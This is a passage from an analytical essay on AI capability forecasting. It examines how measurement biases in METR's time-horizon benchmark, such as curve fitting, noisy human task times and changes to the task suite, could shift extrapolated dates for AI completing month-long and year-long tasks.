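Forecasting errors are another argument that the biases, taken together, understate progress. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that frontier scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 30 percentage points in a year, and that models saturate tests within months even though the test designers expected them to stay hard for years.

METR's Ajeya Cotra also had to revise a forecast quickly. In January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

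Extending METR's slow long-run trend from that 12-hour figure gives about 36 hours by the end of the year, well above Cotra's central forecast. But this result depends heavily on one noisy measurement, which Cotra warned against taking literally. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 7 hours. Extending the same trend from 7 hours gives about 22 hours, close to her January prediction.

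People can underestimate scores without underestimating useful ability. If a forecaster correctly predicts how much better AI will get at programming but doesn't expect laboratories to train their models for the test, scores will beat the forecast even though the prediction about programming was right. Likewise, predicting METR's chart perfectly wouldn't show that the chart tracks useful work, which would take results from outside the test. Humanity's Last Exam is an especially weak example of underestimated ability, because the way its questions were filtered made a steep rise in scores more likely.

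Ceilings hide less progress when evaluators require a higher success rate. Marcus makes this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* about Claude Mythos Preview, which reached a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and almost exhausted METR's tasks, but still had plenty of room left at 80%. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, also thinks 50% is too low a bar for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. OpenAI's data give his view some support, since horizons seem to have grown much more slowly at 80% than at 50%.

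Faulty questions, ceilings and poor elicitation make some scores too low, but that doesn't rebut Naam, because he isn't arguing about how many test tasks a model can solve. A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro can be too low even if the model fails at most long tasks inside OpenAI.

### A wrong level with the right slope

METR mainly defends its trend by arguing that the slope can be right even if every horizon is wrong. The evidence for this is fairly good over METR's full history, since neither messier tasks nor large errors in the human times changed the measured pace much. The five-month estimate from OpenAI's data at 50% success adds weak support from real work.

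Even a large gap in level matters much less if the slope is right. Naam concedes that under exponential growth a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so he also needs to show that the gap is widening. His disagreement with METR therefore depends mainly on the slope.

But errors cancel only if they are the same for short and long tasks, and the latest time horizons depend on long tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates. METR describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

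The defence is therefore weakest for the speed-up of the past year or two. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's measured horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that the difference could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein warned on social media, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI poses another problem for this defence. According to the Russian report, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 5 points per doubling, the 80% horizon should double about every 3.7 months, but the rough estimate from OpenAI's real tasks is 19 months. The estimate for the 50% horizon, five months, is much closer. If better data for short tasks confirmed the slow growth at 80%, METR's slope would be a poor guide to reliable work at OpenAI, even if it still worked well for tasks that succeed half the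 time.

The rate of progress can also change after it has been measured correctly. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, progress could slow when spending does, though the earlier measurements would still be right.

### Overstated on what scale?

Another position is that nobody can answer the question without an agreed scale of ability. Suppose a model's horizon doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8. Progress is steady if measured in doublings, but speeding up if measured in hours. It may be slowing down if measured as the share of a company's jobs that the model can do, provided most of those jobs take less than an hour. All three descriptions can be accurate, so calling one an overstatement makes no sense until someone chooses what to measure.

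How hard a task is for people isn't a neutral scale either. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of protein folding, which is very hard for people but may be easier for AI. The author also suspects that reports about FrontierMath emphasised its hardest problems when models had solved easier ones. Benchmark makers also change their tests as models change, which makes progress harder to judge.

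This objection is stronger against claims about rates, such as the claim that progress doubled in speed in 2024, than against claims about thresholds. Whether an agent can complete 80% of a fixed set of week-long jobs doesn't depend on any scale of ability. Stretching the scale moves the agent's position and the threshold together, so the agent still passes the threshold on the same date.

The problem returns with extrapolation, because a trend that is straight when measured in doublings will usually curve on another scale. A forecaster can therefore define a target without a scale of ability, but has to assume one to predict when AI will reach it. The choice of scale makes little difference if the target is just beyond present results, but a large difference if it is distant.

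### What would settle it

Several tests could separate these positions:

- Evaluators could run the same old and new models on METR's tasks and on a fixed set of real jobs. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed constant, METR's defence would be right for that kind of work. A widening ratio would mean that the benchmark trend is too steep, and a narrowing one that it is too flat.
- OpenAI could time both newcomers and its own staff on a sample of the tasks it gives to agents. If newcomers took 10 times as long, most of Naam's gap in level could be a difference in human times.
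- Companies could publish success rates for tasks of a few minutes as well as a few hours, for the same mix of work each month. These would show whether the 80% horizon is really growing so slowly.
- Someone could rerun several generations of models on the sound tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, with the project history hidden and web access blocked. A steeper rise than the published one would support understatement, and a flatter one would support overstatement.
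- Forecasters could predict the results of paid work that customers judge, alongside benchmark scores. If their predictions were too low only for the benchmarks, the earlier forecasting errors would tell us little about useful ability.
- Researchers could recalculate the trend on several reasonable scales. If all of them showed a speed-up in the same years, the lack of an agreed scale would matter much less.

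Comparing the benchmark with real jobs could reveal a large error in the slope fairly soon. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the benchmark horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. If the horizon on real jobs doubled every 19 months, the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-job horizon would grow more than fourfold in that time. If it doubled every five months, the ratio would grow by only about 30%, too little to detect when a single horizon estimate can be wrong by a factor of two.

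## How far could these biases move an extrapolated date?

The size of the effect depends on the doubling time. In METR's data, this is about 7 months for the long-run trend since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. The midpoint of the last two is 110 days, or 3.6 months, which matches the growth of about tenfold a year reported in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the January 2026 data. The true figure may be a little longer, because METR made those two estimates before it corrected its curve fitting in March. Newsroom America reports four months. The calculations below use 3.6 months as the fast rate and 7 months as the slow one.

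### Level errors

If the measured horizon is twice the true one, one more doubling remains, and the date moves back by one doubling time.

| Overstatement of the present horizon | Delay at the fast rate | Delay at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

METR used this arithmetic in an early version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), to argue that in under a decade agents would independently do a large share of week-long software tasks, even if every measurement were off by a factor of 10. A two-year delay matters little to a forecast that broad, but it matters a lot to someone who expects a particular ability next year.

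Several gaps from earlier sections would delay an extrapolated date by months or years. The factor of 5 to 7 for much messier jobs adds 8 to 10 months at the fast rate and 16 to 20 at the slow one. Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI's research tasks adds 18 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. METR's factor of 40 to 100 for visual computer use adds 19 to 24 months at the fast rate and 37 to 47 at the slow one. Each delay applies only to forecasts about that kind of work.

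A forecaster can also create a level error by starting from a single model's estimate. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. At the fast rate, a forecast that starts from 12 hours is 5 months too early if the true value was 5 hours, and 9 months too late if it was 66. Starting from the trend line averages out some of this noise.

### Slope errors

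Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's original chart, had a horizon of about 16 hours in May 2026. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the real figure could be longer. Reaching a working month (167 hours) from 16 hours would take 3.4 doublings, and a working year (2,000 hours) would take 7.

| Target | Fast rate | Slow rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
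| 2,000 hours | 25 months | 49 months | 24 months |

Choosing the wrong METR trend line therefore moves the nearer date by one year and the further date by two. At the fast rate, an error in the level would have to be tenfold to move a date by a year.

### How METR's curve fitting affects the horizon

METR's March 2026 note examines how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. It was prompted by a mistake in fitting the curve that links task length to success. METR's software penalised large values of the slope *β*, so every curve came out slightly too flat. This tended to understate the 50% horizons of weak models and overstate those of strong ones, which makes a trend line too steep. The largest correction, 20%, is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the latest models in a two-year trend, it would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 3.8.

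The method still has a similar distortion. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. If a model passes 90% of a group of tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to reduce the large penalty for those failures. This raises the task length at which the curve crosses 50% and lowers the length at which it drops below 80%.

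METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, including curves with thicker tails and simple rolling averages. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. At the fast rate, the original fit could therefore make a forecast for 50% success up to 2 months too early and one for 80% success up to 3.6 months too late.

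The 50% and 80% horizons also aren't independent measurements, so agreement between their trends doesn't count as two separate confirmations. Both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, as METR explains in its January note. As a result, a model's 80% horizon may fall when it gets better at the hardest tasks it can sometimes do.

### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

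METR's method treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, but these times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true time, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4.

This noise biases horizon estimates upward near the top of the range. Suppose many tasks really take 8 hours, but timing errors put some of them down as 4 hours and others as 20. A model that solves half of all 8-hour tasks will also solve about half of those listed as 20 hours, so the fitted curve will overstate its horizon. Lower in the range, longer tasks whose times were underestimated roughly cancel this effect. Near the top there are few such tasks, because nothing in the suite exceeds 30 hours. The tasks listed as longest are therefore partly those with the largest upward errors, as is also true of record scores.

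In the first of two tests of this effect, METR capped task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

The other test was a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). METR added extra noise to the lengths, recalculated the horizons 200 times at each noise level, and fitted

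horizon with extra noise / measured horizon = e^(bλ)

where *λ* is the amount of extra noise as a multiple of what the data already contain, and *b* measures how strongly noise stretches the horizon. Setting *λ* to −1 estimates the horizon without any noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes lengthened it by 150%. METR's rough estimate for leading models is a 30% reduction in the horizon, but METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. At the fast rate, a 30% reduction would delay the extrapolated date by 2 months, and the full range would delay it by 0 to 5 months.

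The correction made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so noise in the task lengths seems to have raised only the newest end of the line and steepened its slope.

### A natural experiment in the choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Its January 2026 move to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, shows how much that choice can matter. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

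When the suite changed, GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, so the ratio between them grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4. That adds 1.3 to 1.9 doublings of apparent progress between the same models. If the old suite had simply been too easy or too hard, all the horizons would have moved in the same direction.

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster starting from a 16-hour horizon would have shortened the projected wait for 167 hours from 18 months to 15, and for 2,000 hours from 38 months to 30. Yet METR points out that most of the new horizons lay within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals describe one model at a time, so moderate shifts in opposite directions at the two ends of the trend line can tilt it without taking any model outside its interval.

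The experiment didn't isolate the effect of changing the tasks, because METR changed its evaluation software at the same time. METR also re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. The results don't show which task suite is right, but they are the best evidence of how far a well-meant change of tasks can move an extrapolated date.

Removing the very short tasks had a smaller effect in METR's original data. Kwa and colleagues found that the 2023–2025 growth rate on the remaining tasks was within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate on the full suite. An 11% error in the doubling time moves the slow forecast for 167 hours by less than 3 months.

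### The faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, which includes human estimates of how long each fix should take. Horizons again grew exponentially, but the doubling time was much shorter than on METR's own tasks.

SWE-bench's estimates of how long tasks take humans are meant for someone who already knows the project, and they may understate an outsider's time more for easy fixes than for hard ones. Suppose an easy fix takes a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 50, while a hard one takes them 2 hours and 4 hours. If an AI system progresses from the easy fix to the hard one, the length of task it can complete has doubled 4.6 times as measured by the maintainer's times, but 2.3 times as measured by the contractor's. The maintainer's times therefore give a doubling time about half as long.

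This explanation is plausible, but Kwa and colleagues offered it only as a possibility. Leaked fixes and heavy preparation for SWE-bench could also have steepened the trend, since both probably helped later models more than earlier ones. Whatever the cause, the same group using the same method got very different slopes from two sets of software tasks.

### Two reanalyses from late 2026

Nguyen and Fithian drop METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. For model *j* and a task of human length *t*, the simpler version of the new formula is

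log(p/(1−p)) = α_j − β × f(log₂ t)

Here *α_j* is the model's ability and *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect makes *f* a straight line. The fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. The correlation matters because 83% of the groups of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

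Fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The new estimates differ most from the old ones for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the reanalysis hardly moves the starting point of a forecast made today. It does affect a trend line that begins in 2023, whose early points lie in the flat stretch.

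Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match the ability estimates *α_j* almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than they match the re-estimated horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on its tasks, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful. Extending the line would then forecast ability, but converting that forecast into hours of human work would require knowing *f* beyond 30 hours.

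ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 keeps METR's curve but varies the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler reports that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by only 14%, and that no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A 10% change in doubling time moves the date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours by 2.5 months at the fast rate and 5 months at the slow one.

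METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, though this is untested. Correcting for it would make the extrapolated dates earlier. If the people on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those on the short ones, a 16-hour horizon would be 32 hours by the standard of the short tasks. If this whole twofold gap arose within the last two years of the trend, the true doubling time would be 3.1 months, and 167 hours would be about 7 months away instead of 12. METR's pay scheme may have had a milder effect in the same direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that METR paid people a bonus for finishing a task faster than everyone else who tried it, which METR describes as pushing the times towards a lower bound.

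The next table converts the measured changes in level into months, for a 50% horizon.

| Change | Effect on recent horizons | Fast rate | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the fitting mistake | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1 month later | Up to 2 months later |
| Use another success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2 months later | Up to 4 months later |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | Under 1 month later | 1–2 months later |
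| Remove noise from task lengths | About 30% shorter | 2 months later | 4 months later |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | 1–2 months earlier | 2–4 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times, either way | 4 months either way | 8 months either way |

### Combining the errors

These rows can't be added up, because some of the corrections overlap. For Opus 4.6, a different curve can shorten METR's horizon by 35% and removing noise can shorten it by about 30%, which together would be 1.1 doublings. But when METR removed the noise under several different curves, the estimates converged on 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, only 0.6 to 0.8 of a doubling below the original 12 hours. The two corrections largely fix the same problem, and capping the lengths is another treatment of the same noise. METR has already removed the fitting mistake, so it needs no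 further correction.

Here is one way to combine the rest, starting from 16 hours:

- Lower the horizon by 0.7 of a doubling for the curve and the noise. Since this mostly affects the newest models, it also lengthens the fast doubling time, from 3.6 months to about 4.0. These two effects have one cause, so they add.
- Raise the horizon by 0.45 of a doubling for failed human attempts. The net reduction is then a quarter of a doubling.
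- Allow one doubling either way for the mix of tasks. A suite with unusually easy long tasks would inflate both the level and the slope, so the late case also has a doubling time 25% longer, about the size of the change in January 2026. The early case has a doubling time shorter by the same factor. At the slow rate, the doubling time instead runs from 5.5 to 7.9 months, the confidence interval in METR's paper.
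- Allow a factor of 2.3 either way for a systematic error in the human times. This has little to do with which tasks METR chose, so the two allowances are roughly independent. Their effects in months combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their sum.

| Target | Rate | Uncorrected | After corrections | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | Fast | 12 months | 15 months | 7–25 months |
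| 167 hours | Slow | 24 months | 25 months | 12–39 months |
| 2,000 hours | Fast | 25 months | 29 months | 19–42 months |
| 2,000 hours | Slow | 49 months | 51 months | 32–67 months |

Counting from May 2026, the full range is December 2026 to August 2029 for a working month and December 2027 to December 2031 for a working year. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, because nobody knows how likely a 2.3-fold error is, and METR measured the 0.7 correction on a different model. A forecaster who thinks the human times are reliable could narrow them considerably.

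Correcting for the biases whose direction is known moves the dates by 1 to 4 months. The allowances for tasks and human times move them several times further, as does switching between the fast and slow rates. Better curve fitting would therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty, and a second suite of long tasks, chosen by someone else and with measured human times, would help much more.

This calculation has no separate estimate for contamination, targeting or shortcuts, because nobody has measured their effect on METR's trend. If they doubled recent measured horizons and left those from two years ago unchanged, correcting for them would lengthen the fast doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.2 and move the 167-hour date from 12 months away to about 19.

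### A trend that changes

The ranges assume that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, and METR's first forecast shows the risk in that assumption. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that horizons would reach 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from the 16-hour horizon of May 2026, horizons would now reach 167 hours in spring 2028 even at the slow rate, before that interval begins.

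METR's data are not enough to tell which trajectory AI progress will follow. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data. The curves fitted past results about equally well and had nearly identical scores for predicting held-out data, but their forecasts differed greatly.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If the fast rate lasts for 12 months from May 2026 and then gives way to the slow rate, the date for reaching 167 hours hardly changes, but reaching 2,000 hours takes 37 months instead of 25.

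Progress could also speed up. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons across the industry sped up by the same factor from a 3.6-month doubling time, 2,000 hours would be 13 months away, with a range of 9 to 17. That assumption is very uncertain because the estimate comes from one company's index. The gap between 13 and 37 months is wider than the range from measurement error at the fast rate.

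Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve *f* might also have another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours. No check on existing tasks can rule that out. If tasks between 16 and 167 hours were all about equally hard for AI, models would go from 16 to 167 hours almost at once. If each doubling were twice as hard as before, the same progress would take 24 months instead of 12.

### The wrong target

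A forecast can also predict METR's chart correctly and still give the wrong date for the event that someone cares about. The success rate is the simplest example. METR's curve gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With *β* between 0.8 and 1, the horizon at 90% success is 9 to 16 times shorter than at 50%. An employer who needs month-long tasks done correctly nine times out of ten would have to wait 11 to 14 months past the 50% date at the fast rate, or 22 to 28 at the slow one. For 99% success, the curve gives a delay of 24 to 30 months past the 50% date at the fast rate. This estimate is very unreliable, because the failures on easy tasks show that the logistic curve fits badly at high success rates.

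The kind of work matters about as much. OpenAI's October success rates on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 13 minutes, about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR measured for a model released months earlier. That gap equals 10 months of progress at the fast rate and 20 at the slow one, though some of it may come from the difference in how long newcomers and insiders take to do the tasks.

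These delays are in addition to the ranges in the table. A forecaster predicting when AI will do reliable work on real research projects would need to add the delay for reliability to the delay for the kind of work, though the two partly overlap if messy tasks are also the ones on which agents are inconsistent. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. If he is right, adding a fixed number of months would not correct for it.
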